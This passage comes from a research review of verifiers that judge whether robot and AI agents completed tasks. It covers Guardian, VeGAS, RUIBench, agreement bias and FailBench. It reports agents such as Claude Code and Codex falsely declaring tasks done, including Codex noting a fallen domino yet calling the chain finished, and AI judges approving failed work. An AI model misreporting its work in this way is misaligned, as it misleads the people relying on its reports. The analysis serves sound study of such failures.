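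The verifier gets video rather than a pair of still images, so it can follow the cup into the drawer. The questions it answers are looser than those in the two systems above. For a "pick up" subtask, it is asked whether the robot has grasped and lifted the named object "or anything else". The questions for placing, opening and closing contain the same phrase. Read literally, they would make it accept the sugar bowl, although it may have learned to be stricter in training. The phrase may be there to stop unfamiliar object names from causing false alarms, since Zhao and colleagues were testing the robot on objects new to its VLA. If so, it reduces false alarms at the risk of accepting the wrong object.

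A strict verifier between subtasks can also prevent a robot from finishing the whole task. Zhao and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system, Agentic Robot, with their own models and found that many episodes failed because the verifier repeatedly rejected the first subtask and the robot never moved on. They blame the wording of the subtasks, which was too far from what the models had learned. It isn't clear how many of the rejections were wrong.

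The full VLA² system succeeded in 76.2% of episodes on the hardest set of unfamiliar objects, compared with 32.0% for OpenVLA alone. Besides using a verifier, the system searches the web, highlights objects in the image and swaps unfamiliar words for familiar ones. Zhao and colleagues removed each of those other parts in turn but never the verifier alone, so its share of the gain is unknown.

All three designs have a further weakness in where they get their account of what should have happened. Tian and colleagues' agent sets its own goals, Wei and colleagues derive the expected effects from the planner's request, and Zhao and colleagues use the planner's list of subtasks. If the planner has misread the request and named the wrong drawer, even a perfect checker that receives only the planner's subtask will approve the result. To catch this error, the checker needs to compare the plan with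 the original instruction.

### Making failures out of successes

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) train a separate model, Guardian, to check both the plan and its execution. To judge whether a plan is correct, Guardian uses the user's instruction, the proposed list of subtasks and an image of the starting scene. To judge whether a subtask succeeded, it uses the instruction, the current subtask and images from before and after the attempt. If a plan names the wrong drawer, the plan check could catch the error before the robot moves.

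Training such a model requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets contain mainly successes. To train AHA, an earlier detector presented in 2024, Duan and colleagues altered successful runs in a simulator so that they failed. Pacaud and colleagues report that AHA's training data came only from simulation and left out planning errors, and that neither the model nor its dataset is public. They extend the method to plans and to recordings of real robots.

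Each faulty plan is a correct list of subtasks with one of five faults introduced. A language model produces two of the faults, changing either an object or a target location or state. Simple rules produce the other three by reordering the steps, deleting a necessary one or inserting one that contradicts the rest.

For simulated executions, they take a successful run and disturb a single subtask in one of four ways:

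- The gripper reaches the right position but doesn't close.
- The gripper closes but misses the object because its position is slightly off.
- The robot handles the wrong object.
- The robot handles the right object but leaves it in the wrong place or state.

Failures are harder to create from recordings of real robots, because the robot's actions can't be changed afterward. Pacaud and colleagues considered editing the images but judged current image models too unreliable about physics. Instead, they create failures in two ways. One method keeps the images and changes the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a spoon in a pot might be paired with an instruction to put it beside the pot. The other keeps the instruction and replaces the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. They also create extra successes by swapping the first and last images and reversing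 the instruction, so "open drawer" becomes "close drawer".

The resulting dataset, GuardianFail-36k, has about 30,900 training examples and 6,000 for validation and testing, balanced between successes and failures. About two-thirds of the examples concern execution and the rest concern plans. A larger model, given the object positions and the cause of the failure, wrote a short chain of reasoning for each example. Pacaud and colleagues made Guardian by fine-tuning InternVL3, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, on these examples.

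This is a clever use of data, but the real half contains no actual accidents. In those images, the robot nearly always acted competently, and only the instruction is wrong or the last image is missing. Guardian can learn from them to match a description to a scene and to detect when nothing has changed. It has to learn what a near miss looks like, such as a cup resting beside the drawer, from the simulated half. The progress model of Zhai and colleagues had a similar gap because it learned from reversed and mismatched recordings of successes.

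Pacaud and colleagues checked whether their invented failures resemble natural ones. They ran the robot system 3D-LOTUS++ on 92 simulated tasks, labelled three failures from each by hand, and found a mix of failures similar to the invented ones. They later attached Guardian to the same system, so the match could be looser for another robot.

The training raised the model's accuracy on held-out examples of the same kinds, from 0.65 to 0.85 on simulated ones and from 0.69 to 0.88 on those from real recordings. Guardian also did well on three real-world test sets that it hadn't trained on, though its results varied more. It still makes the kind of error that matters most here. In one example, it accepted a grasp even though the gripper had missed the plate.

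### What Guardian does for task success

A more accurate verifier is useful only if the robot can act on its verdicts. Pacaud and colleagues connected Guardian to 3D-LOTUS++, which combines a language-model planner with a separate policy for the motions. When Guardian rejects a plan or a subtask, the system replans using Guardian's written reasons or repeats the motion, up to three times.

In simulation, over ten unfamiliar tasks with 100 episodes each, average success rose from 45% without a verifier to 54% with Guardian. Success at sliding a block to a target rose from 7% to 31% and at opening a top drawer from 54% to 75%, but at lifting a red duck it rose only from 38% to 42%. After a verifier rejects a failed attempt, the robot still has to be capable of doing better on the next one.

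The real-robot results are more revealing. The arm put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half the runs, a person interfered by moving an object or swapping it for the wrong one. The table shows totals across the three tasks.

| Verifier | Normal runs | Runs with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| InternVL3 without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
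| InternVL3 with failure training, direct answer | 41 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| Guardian, with failure training and written reasoning | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

Adding an untrained verifier made the robot worse in normal runs and much better in disturbed ones. We can see how this could happen from a simple model with one retry. Keep *s* for the robot's success rate, here without a verifier, and *m* and *a* for the verifier's rates of missed failures and false alarms. Let *r* be the chance that a retry repairs a real failure, and *d* the chance that an unnecessary retry spoils a finished task. Then

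change in success rate = (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*)*r* − *s* *a* *d*.

The first term is the gain from catching failures, and the second is the loss from false alarms. Suppose a mediocre verifier has *m* = *a* = 0.4, with *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.5. These four values are invented, but the success rates come from the table. In normal runs, where *s* is about 0.57, the verifier lowers success by about 4 percentage points. In disturbed runs, where *s* is 0.15, it raises success by about 12 points. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the robot fails so often in disturbed runs that retrying usually helps, even when the verifier is unreliable.

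For the same reason, it's hard to credit the whole improvement over "none" to good judgement. The robot without a verifier got no retries, and Pacaud and colleagues didn't test one that retried at random. Comparing the untrained verifier with Guardian is fairer, since both could trigger the same number of retries. Success was higher with Guardian, rising from 28 to 44 in normal runs and from 25 to 38 in disturbed ones. This is good evidence that a verifier's competence matters, but the experiment didn't test whether separation matters. Every verifier was separate from the acting system, and no run had 3D-LOTUS++'s own planner judge the result.

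### Separation doesn't create competence

The main objection to a separate checker is that a judge can be fully independent of the robot and still be unable to distinguish a good grasp from a near miss, as with the untrained InternVL3. Using another session or model as the judge may replace the actor's errors with new ones, and the new judge may lack information that the actor had.

Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Think Twice, Act Once*, using a different kind of check. Their method, VeGAS, judges actions before the robot carries them out, so the result is only indirect evidence about judging outcomes. At each step, a planner proposes 16 candidate actions, each with its reasoning. A verifier answers yes or no, five times per candidate, to whether the action is correct, and the robot carries out the one with the highest average score.

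Singhi and colleagues used the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for the planner and the verifier. They fine-tuned the planner on household tasks and tested the verifier both with and without training. On LangR, a benchmark of rephrased and extended instructions, the planner succeeded 65% of the time alone, 64% with the untrained verifier and 71% with the trained one. On EB-ALFRED, another household benchmark, the figures were 44%, 44% and 49%. The pattern was the same with Gemma models, which scored 48%, 48% and 51% on EB-ALFRED.

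So the verifier did not help until it had been trained to recognize mistakes. In an approach much like Guardian's, the researchers used a large language model to turn successful runs into failed ones, for example by choosing the wrong object or trying to pick up a racket before finding it. The model also generated explanations of why each action was right or wrong, and the researchers trained the verifier on a balanced set of these explanations. The trained verifier also helped planners it had not been used with before, raising one with 72 billion parameters from 30% to 38%.

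Someone who favours separate checkers can accept all this and reply that a checker can be trained to be competent. That seems fair, and training may even be easier for a separate model, because it can concentrate on failures without any risk to the robot's motor skills. But if the benefit comes from seeing many failures rather than from being separate, the acting model might get much of it from the same examples. Neither Guardian nor VeGAS compares a separate checker with an acting model trained on the same failures.

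Another test by Singhi and colleagues shows how easily a separate checker can depend on the actor. They trained a version of the verifier that received no camera image, only text that included the proposed action and the planner's reasoning. It matched the version with images on LangR, at 71%, and nearly matched it on EB-ALFRED, at 47.5% compared with 49%. Singhi and colleagues suggest that the planner's reasoning already describes the scene. This works as long as the description is right. If the planner mistakes a sugar bowl for a cup and writes that it is holding the cup, a verifier without an image can't detect the mistake.

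## Whether false success claims come from missing evidence or from poor judgement

A false completion claim can come from missing evidence, such as when the cup has fallen out of every camera's view, or from poor judgement of a visible failure, such as when the cup is standing next to the drawer. We can find out how common each case is by reviewing false claims and checking whether the images the robot already had showed the failure, as Bai and colleagues did for RUIBench.

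### What RUIBench measured

RUIBench has 30 simulated tasks in five groups. Some tasks require general knowledge, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi, and some require copying an example, such as a house of blocks. The other three groups require the robot to search for something hidden, react in time, or make precise contact, as when it seats a graphics card in its slot. Success often requires following rules as well as reaching a final state. In one task, the robot has to find a coin under one of four shells but may lift only one.

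The two agents were Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each used 13 interfaces, which ranged from setting joint angles to calling whole skills such as "pick". The agents issued actions either one per reply or inside a short program. To analyze completion claims, Bai and colleagues used one layout of each task, which gave 390 episodes per agent. A scorer hidden from the agents judged each episode from the recorded positions of the objects.

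The paper reports percentages, and the counts below follow from them.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes | 117 | 110 |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 96 (82.1%) | 78 (70.9%) |
| All completion claims | 369 | 358 |
| Share of claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |

Subtracting the false success claims from the total leaves 273 true claims for Claude Code and 280 for Codex, the same as the number of episodes each agent completed. So both agents claimed success whenever they completed a task, and their only errors were false claims of success. If we generously assume that an agent recognised every failure it didn't claim as a success, balanced accuracy is 0.59 for Claude Code and 0.65 for Codex.

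These rates come from simulation. In five of the tasks on a real arm, Claude Code succeeded in 39.4% of episodes and Codex in 56.9%. If the agents missed failures as often on the real arm as in simulation, about 56% of Claude Code's success claims and 35% of Codex's would be false. This projection could be wrong because the real tasks may well be easier or harder to judge.

### Failures in frames the agent already had

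For 23 of the tasks, Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge the instruction, the task's hint and the last image the agent had received from each camera before declaring the task done. The judge had to decide from these images alone whether the task had succeeded, and give a reason. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false success claims and 80.9% of Codex's, which is consistent with 33 of 47 claims and 38 of 47 claims respectively.

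GPT-6 Astra judged both Codex and Claude Code. Codex runs on the same model, so only the context changed. For Claude Code, both the model and the context changed, so the 70.2% doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 would have caught its own mistakes in a fresh session. Bai and colleagues describe what the judge received but don't reproduce its prompt, so it's also unclear how strict its instructions were.

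False alarms also matter, because a judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim. This judge rejected only 4.6% of Claude Code's true completions and 1.3% of Codex's. Its balanced accuracy on these claims was therefore about 0.83 for Claude Code and 0.90 for Codex. The agents had accepted all of the claims, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50 by definition.

The choice of tasks makes the false-alarm rates look better. Bai and colleagues left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in the last frame, such as playing a tune on a xylophone, because the judge rejected many true completions of them. They left out a seventh, folding a T-shirt, because neither agent succeeded at it on the layout they used.

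Those exclusions limit the conclusion quite a lot. If the counts above are right, the seven excluded tasks account for 49 of Claude Code's 96 false claims and 31 of Codex's 78. The test therefore shows that the last images were enough to expose about a third of all Claude Code's false claims and about half of Codex's. We don't know whether they were enough to expose the rest. In the T-shirt task, a 2 cm misalignment covers only about eight pixels in the head camera's image, so missing evidence is a plausible explanation for the false claims on that task.

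Some failures on the other 23 tasks were probably invisible to the judge as well. If the robot lifted two shells to find the coin, the last frame might look like a success. The agent had a record of both lifts, so it would have made the wrong claim despite having better evidence than the judge.

Two of Codex's episodes suggest that noticing a problem isn't enough to prevent a false success claim. In one, the robot had to stand dominoes in a row so that a pendulum would topple them onto a bell. Codex mentioned in its closing report that a blue domino had fallen over, but still presented the chain as finished. The same model, given only the last images in a fresh session, answered that the fallen domino broke the chain. In the other episode, Codex had to capture a black king with a white knight. It reported that it had disturbed two pawns and that the knight was lying on its side, but again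 declared the task done.

In both cases Codex had the relevant fact and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The reports are still more honest than a bare "done" because they mention the fallen domino. The available choices may also have contributed. An agent can stop only by declaring the task done or giving up, and neither option fits a chain with one domino down.

### Did the agents fail to look again?

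Bai and colleagues report that Claude Code made 69.7% of its false success claims without another observation, and Codex made 92.1% of its claims that way. These percentages match 23 of the 33 false claims that the judge recognised for Claude Code and 35 of the 38 for Codex, so they probably cover only the recognised claims.

Agents that claimed success without requesting another observation still had images, because the software returns new ones from every camera after each reply that moves an arm. Another observation could have helped, since the scene keeps changing during the eight seconds that the simulator allows for each reply, and a wobbling domino might fall in that time. But in the 33 and 38 recognised cases, the images already showed enough for a judge to reject the claim.

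It would help to know how often the agents skipped the extra look before *true* claims. If Codex skipped it before nine in ten of those as well, skipping it wouldn't explain why some of its claims were false.

Another comparison weakly suggests that observing less often does matter. Claude Code ran 90 episodes in each of three forms: one action per reply, a fixed sequence of actions with results only at the end, and a program that could observe and adapt as it ran. Across the three forms, the share of failures that ended in a claim of success rose from 71% (27 of 38) to 77% (24 of 31) to 86% (19 of 22), while the typical number of replies fell from 29 to 14. But the programs also produced the fewest failures and the fewest false claims, so they may have prevented the obvious failures and left the ones that are hard to notice. With only 22 failures in the last group, the rise could also easily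 be chance.

### Checking the grasp instead of the task

If agents don't draw the right conclusion from images, a designer could try telling them directly when something has gone wrong. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, based on the robot's state and camera measurements. On 149 human-labelled examples, the checks agreed with the labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements.

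The researchers then compared three conditions over 60 episodes each. Again, the counts follow from the published percentages.

| Condition | Succeeded | Failed | Failed, but claimed complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Failed actions reported to the agent | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and retried automatically | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The number of false claims barely changed, although the percentages fell steadily. The last percentage is lower mainly because more episodes failed. A difference of one or two episodes is far too small to show that either kind of check helped or did harm. The automatic retries also rarely worked, with only 2 of 32 corrections rescuing a failed grasp.

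Bai and colleagues conclude that feedback on individual actions can't replace verification of the task. That is surely right, though the reasoning supports it better than this experiment does. On the real arm, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the spacing between them and declared the task complete. A check that each domino had landed where the program put it could have passed all three. The experiment's result could also be explained by inaccurate checks, since they disagree with people on one placement in five and so would miss some failures of individual actions.

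### A lower rate on LIBERO-10

Current models don't always make false success claims at a high rate. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) had six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, control a simulated arm on LIBERO-10, a standard set of ten long tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. Each model ran 100 episodes at each of three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 1,800 episodes, of which 1,400 failed. The models gave up in 681 of the failures and declared the task done in 287. The other 432 reached a limit of some kind.

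On LIBERO-10, 20.5% of failed episodes ended in a completion claim, compared with 70.9% and 82.1% in RUIBench. The share of claims that were false can't be compared, because on LIBERO-10 it is 100% by design. The simulator checks for success after every small step of motion and ends the episode as soon as the task is complete, so a model can claim completion only when it hasn't finished.

The prompt may explain part of the gap. It instructs the model to confirm each move from the next observation, warns that a closed gripper doesn't mean a successful grasp, and tells the model to declare success only when the latest observation clearly shows the requested final state. But the tasks, interfaces and most of the models also differ. Overall success was only 22.2%, and many of the failures were presumably obvious. For example, a model that never picked up the mug has little reason to report that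 it is on the plate. Espinola and colleagues don't compare their prompt with one that lacks these warnings, and they don't split their total of 287 by model.

Each request, including those where the model falsely claimed success, contained the full text of the episode so far, with the model's notes on why it made each move, but images from only the last two observations. If the model wrote early on that it had picked up the soup, later requests still included that sentence but no longer included the image from that moment.

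One published example resembles the sugar bowl case. The instruction was to put the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in a basket. Claude Opus 5.5, at low effort, put in the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup, left the soup on the table and called "done". It may have misidentified the ketchup from the start and repeated the mistake when it judged the result, or it may have trusted its notes, but we can't tell which from a single example.

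A model that assumed its commands had worked would soon be wrong about where things were, because the arm often moved much less than commanded. Depending on the model, the arm covered an average of only 64–72% of the commanded distance, and 21–36% of motions covered less than half.

### A bias towards approval

Multimodal models (those that take images as well as text) also tend to approve what other agents did even when it was wrong, so this kind of error doesn't require a model to be committed to its own plan. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this tendency agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. Most of their evidence comes from web browsing and computer use, where they collected about 1,300 attempts and compared the models' verdicts with those of scripts that had access to the true outcome.

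In one example, the agent had to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart. It added one of the search results without sorting by price, and the judge approved the attempt and wrote a justification. Across 14 model configurations, judges accepted 80% to 96% of the successful attempts but caught only 34% to 78% of the failures, with GPT-5 catching the most. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones were less biased toward approval, so newer judges may well do better.

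The usual remedies did little. On the web tasks, asking the judge to reason first raised the share of failures caught only from 44% to 47%, and a majority vote over eight answers brought it to 48%. Asking only for a choice between success and failure lowered it to 36%. Voting removes random errors, but it doesn't help when the wrong answer is already the more likely one. If each answer about a failed attempt has a 48% chance of being right, the majority of nine independent answers is right only about 45% of the time.

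Agreement bias differs from a preference for one's own work. It appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, and it also appeared when the judge's input left out the agent's text. This happened even though the prompts told the judge not to assume that the work was correct. *FailBench* reports a similar bias towards success among judges of robot attempts. A fresh context should therefore remove the influence of the agent's plan but not necessarily the agreement bias, which might account for some of the false claims that Bai and colleagues' judge accepted.

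### Stating the criteria first

Andrade and colleagues noticed that the models could often describe how to do a task properly but didn't apply that knowledge when judging. Their remedy, Self-Grounded Verification, splits the judgement into two steps.

1. The model receives the task and the opening screenshot, but not the attempt. It describes how someone would normally accomplish a task of this kind.
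2. The model receives the attempt together with its own description, and judges the one in light of the other.

In the phone case example, the first step might produce "sort by price and check that the case is opaque". The second step then compares the agent's clicks with those criteria. The order matters because a model that writes its criteria and its verdict in one answer tends to fit the criteria to the attempt. Tian and colleagues' checker also works from a goal fixed in advance, but the acting agent writes that goal.

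On the web and computer tasks, the method raised the share of failures caught for every model, to between 51% and 87%. The largest gain was 25 percentage points, for GPT-4.1 Mini. Some models also rejected more successful attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 76% of failures, up from 55%, but it also wrongly judged 12% of successes to be failures, up from 6%. GPT-5 improved less, from 78% to 87%, and wrongly rejected one more success in every hundred.

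The judge's feedback also helped agents that were still working. An agent alone succeeded on 45% of the web tasks, compared with 46% when an ordinary judge reviewed its work and 54% when the judge stated its criteria first. On the computer tasks, the success rates were 22%, 24% and 27%.

### The robot results

There is much less evidence from robotics. Andrade and colleagues used one simulated task, in which an arm inserts an L-shaped hook into a base and then hangs a wrench on it. A policy trained on demonstrations controlled the arm. Every 20 time steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared an image of the current scene with what the task required, and if the attempt seemed to be going wrong, the policy replanned its next motions.

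| Supervision | Completed at least one part | Completed both parts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without the model as judge | 34 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Ordinary judge | 39 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Judge that first predicts the expected scene | 36 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

Andrade and colleagues attribute the ordinary judge's poor result to agreement bias, because the judge helped the policy through the first part of the task but not to the end. That is possible, but each step in the last column is a difference of only four episodes, and even the gap between 8 and 16 could plausibly be due to chance.

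Another problem with the comparison is that the two judges' prompts differ in more than the extra step. For example, only the ordinary judge's prompt mentions dropped tools, and only the other judge has to predict how the scene should look at that moment. The baseline also seems to have had an advantage, because the first version of the paper by Andrade and colleagues describes it as oracle supervision, in which the simulator's own record of which parts were complete triggered replanning. Most importantly for completion claims, the robot experiment reports how often the arm succeeded but not how many failures each judge missed. It is still unknown whether stating the criteria first makes a robot's verdict more accurate.

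### Separating the causes

When the failure was visible, three explanations for false claims remain. The agent may not have looked again, it may have been committed to its plan and its own account of events, or it may tend to approve whatever it judges. Not looking again can't fully explain the false claims in RUIBench, because the fresh judge succeeded without new images. Codex's results best fit the second explanation, since the same model caught 38 of 47 false claims once it no longer had the history.

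But besides lacking the plan and notes, the judge in a fresh session had a much shorter context, a direct question about success and no other task. It also didn't have to decide whether to use more of a limited budget. Any of these differences might have made it more accurate.

A better experiment would keep the model, the images, the question and the form of the answer the same, and vary only the accompanying text. Researchers could take saved episodes from just before the agent stopped, including successes and failures that it didn't claim, and ask the acting model for a verdict in each of these contexts:

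- the complete session, with its plans, notes, commands and results
- the same record, presented as the work of another robot
- the commands and results without the plans and notes
- the instruction alone
- the instruction plus unrelated text as long as the original session

If the model misses more failures with the complete session than with the instruction alone, the history worsens its judgement. The unrelated text would show how much of that effect comes from length alone. Removing the plans and notes tests whether the model's own account misleads it, and presenting the record as another robot's work tests whether it matters whose account it is. Comparing the verdict in the complete session with the agent's original decision would show whether asking the question makes a difference. I suspect it would in cases like the fallen domino, where Codex had already written down the answer.

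To separate missing evidence from poor judgement, people would need to label beforehand whether the images show the failure. Bai and colleagues let the judge, GPT-6 Astra, decide this, so a visible failure that it overlooked counts as invisible. Human labels would also help distinguish a bias towards approval from weak vision. A judge biased towards approval misses many failures but raises few false alarms, whereas one that can't make out the scene should make more errors of both kinds.

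The researchers could then repeat each condition with a new image of the final scene, to test the effect of looking again, and with the criteria stated first. Most of this needs no new robot runs. Bai and colleagues recorded 1,950 simulated episodes per agent and analysed the claims in a fifth of them. At the same rates, the full set would contain about 480 false claims by Claude Code and 380 by Codex, enough to detect differences too small to find in 47 cases.

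## Whether a different model makes the same mistakes

If the planner mistakes a sugar bowl for a cup, a second model that is usually right can still make the same mistake and approve the planner's false claim. So to judge how much a checker adds, we need to know both how accurate it is and whether it goes wrong on the same attempts as the model it is checking.

### What correlation does to a second opinion

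Suppose a robot reports success only when two judges both accept the attempt. Of the failed attempts, the first judge wrongly accepts a share *a* and the second a share *b*. If their errors on these attempts are independent, both judges wrongly accept a share *ab*.

To allow for errors that aren't independent, score each judge 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variances of the two scores are *a*(1 − *a*) and *b*(1 − *b*). Their covariance is the share of failures that both judges miss, minus *ab*. The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, and rearranging gives

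share of failures that both miss = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The table shows the result when each judge misses 30% of failures.

| Correlation *ρ* | Failures that both miss | Second judge's miss rate on failures the first accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

The last column is the second divided by *a*. This column matters most for a completion claim, because the checker can prevent a false claim only after the actor has accepted a failure. At a correlation of 0.5, a checker that missed 30% of failures in its own tests would miss 65% of the failures that reach it in use.

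Correlated errors between the actor and a checker do less harm when the actor is a very poor judge of its own success. In RUIBench, Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed episodes. A checker that missed 30% of those failures could miss at most 37% of the ones Claude Code had accepted (0.30/0.82), even if it caught every other failure. As agents get better at noticing their own failures, the ones they still accept may become more unusual, making a checker's overall miss rate a worse guide to how often it misses them.

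Requiring both judges to accept causes fewer false alarms when their errors are correlated. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of successes, the pair rejects 19% of successes when the errors are independent but only 10% when they always coincide. Adding an identical second judge therefore causes no extra false alarms, though it also doesn't protect against accepting failures that the first judge missed.

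### Thirteen judges on the same attempts

*FailBench* is the largest comparison of robot judges on the same set of attempts. It has 2,197 attempts, including 1,176 failures, from 14 public sources (12 real and two simulated). About three-quarters of the failures happened naturally, whereas many earlier benchmarks used staged or edited ones. Each of the 13 judges received the instruction and the recording, and had to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

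The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77 across the sources, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.75. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and the weakest judge scored 0.50, the same as guessing. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so current models may well do better.

Scores depended heavily on what the judge had to see. On a source in which people used a robot arm to assemble parts on a task board, no judge scored above 0.60, and the average was 0.52. The researchers suggest that the judges may lack knowledge of the board or have trouble with small, precise movements. A fully seated peg can differ from a partly seated one by only a few dozen pixels.

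The five judges built to detect robot failures did worse than most of the general-purpose models, and all five scored below the models they were fine-tuned from. Guardian, the checker that Pacaud and colleagues trained on altered successes, came closest to its base model, with 0.627 against 0.629. It did better on two sources that its own developers had released than on the other 11, where it scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639.

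RoboFAC-7B's published score hides how often it labels successes as failures. Its reported accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done nearly as well. *FailBench* tested the model on 30 successes and 30 failures from the same source, and it labelled all the failures and 28 of the successes as failures.

RoboJev, the judge that Chen trained on more than 52,000 robot episodes, shows a milder version of the same pattern. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new episodes from the robot model it had trained on. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, it ranked a random success above a random failure 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than its base model (90.0%). The skill a judge gains from training on failures may not carry over to a different robot.

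### Do they fail on the same attempts?

*FailBench* also measures how much the judges' errors overlap. For each pair of judges, it divides the number of attempts that both judged wrongly by the number that at least one judged wrongly. The score ranges from 0, when the two share no errors, to 1, when they make exactly the same ones. The average over all 78 pairs was 0.28. The researchers take this as a sign that the judges mostly fail on different attempts and might do better in combination.

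That reading needs a comparison with chance. If two judges err independently, at overall rates *p* and *q*, their expected overlap is

*pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*).

The errors of two judges that guess would overlap at 0.33 by chance, while those of two judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap at 0.05. So an overlap of 0.28 could mean almost no correlation between poor judges or a strong correlation between good ones.

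The next table makes the comparison for five pairs. The figures are approximate, calculated from the published scores using one minus pooled balanced accuracy as each judge's error rate. This is reasonable because successes and failures are nearly equal in number.

| First judge, second judge | Measured overlap | Overlap if independent | Second judge wrong overall | Second judge wrong when the first is wrong |
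|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma-4-31B | 0.27 | 0.14 | 24% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.17 | 33% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Guardian | 0.35 | 0.18 | 39% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 35% | 61% |
| RoboFAC-7B, HY-Embodied-0.5 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 47% | 13% |

The two best judges, Gemini and Gemma, make mistakes on the same attempts about twice as often as they would by chance, a correlation of roughly 0.23. Their errors are far from identical, but Gemma is much less reliable on the attempts that Gemini gets wrong. The errors of the two Qwen models, which differ mainly in size, are more closely correlated, at about 0.36. Guardian's errors correlate with Gemini's at about 0.31, even though the two models come from different developers and Guardian had special training.

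The last pair, RoboFAC-7B and HY-Embodied-0.5, shares far fewer errors than expected by chance because the two models are biased in opposite directions. RoboFAC-7B labels nearly everything a failure, so it errs mostly on successes. HY-Embodied-0.5 errs mostly on failures, and it detected only 2 of 30 in a source that contained only failures. Pairs like this lower the average overlap without giving a designer two useful judges to combine.

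The same effect can work in the opposite direction. Two judges that both lean towards "success" will share many errors in the pooled figures, even if their misses are independent among the failures. The formula for completion claims requires the overlap among failures alone, which the benchmark doesn't report. So 0.23 suggests that the errors are correlated, but it shouldn't be used in that formula.

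Researchers studying text models have started to correct for chance in a similar way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. It then compares that share with the one expected from the two models' error rates and other models' wrong answers.

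### Three judges or a closer look

A majority vote among the three strongest judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best of the three alone, at roughly triple the cost. On the assembly tasks, the vote scored 0.55, worse than Gemini's 0.60.

Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 0.82. The shortfall is easiest to see in the 134 attempts that all three judges got wrong. *FailBench* calls this "only 134" and treats it as a reason to try a vote, but independent errors would have produced a little over 40, about a third as many. (The paper says "misclassified by any of the top three", but it must mean all three, since each judge alone was wrong on hundreds of attempts.)

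Even so, correlation explains only part of the disappointing result. If the judges' errors had been independent, the error rate would have fallen only from about 24% to 18%, because three judges that are each wrong a quarter of the time often produce a wrong majority by chance.

Changing what one judge sees worked about as well as adding two more judges. The method has two steps:

1. A model receives the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, but not the outcome. It draws a rectangle around the region that should settle whether the attempt worked.
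2. The judge receives the usual frames from the fixed cameras, cropped to that rectangle, and the full frames from moving cameras such as one on the wrist.

When Gemini 3 Flash both drew the crop rectangles and judged success, cropping raised balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain was largest, about 11 points, on a simulated source where the important object was small compared with the workspace. Results were worse with cropping on three of the 13 sources that contain both successes and failures. Gemma also improved with Gemini's rectangles, from 0.768 to 0.787.

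Blacking out everything outside the rectangle scored 0.784, nearly as high as cropping, while enlarging the cropped image to its original size scored only 0.774. So the benefit seems to come from removing distractions rather than from making the object bigger. This also suggests that some shared errors come from the wide view all the judges receive, so a second model with the same view may be just as distracted by the rest of the table.

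However, cropping can't show what the camera didn't record. On the assembly tasks, it raised Gemini's score only from 0.567 to 0.591, still close to chance.

### Where shared errors come from

The simplest explanation for shared errors is that some attempts are hard to judge. Any judge would struggle to see that a peg has stopped just short of its hole, and none could see a cup that has fallen behind a drawer. Excluding the two judges that nearly always answered "failure", the other 11 all got the same 59 attempts wrong. If their errors were independent, we would expect no such attempts.

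Some of these could be errors in the labels instead. When a source records a success as a failure, every judge that recognizes the success appears wrong, which inflates the correlation. The researchers checked about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced attempts with wrong or ambiguous labels, so some bad labels probably remain in the rest. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in a robot system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of its failed episodes, the test for success either contradicted the instruction or included a condition that the instruction didn't mention.

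Different models may also make the same mistakes because they share habits of judgement. *FailBench* examines some of Gemma's reasoning and finds that it often mentioned an ambiguity and then resolved it in favour of success. When a toy had come to rest at the mouth of a drawer, Gemma wrote that it might be in the drawer or just at it, then judged the attempt a success without deciding which. In another case, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but Gemma wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl.

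More reasoning doesn't seem to fix these mistakes, since Gemma reasoned longer on average when it was wrong. But these observations come from one model and an informal reading of a small share of its errors. If other models share this tendency, they will accept many of the same ambiguous failures.

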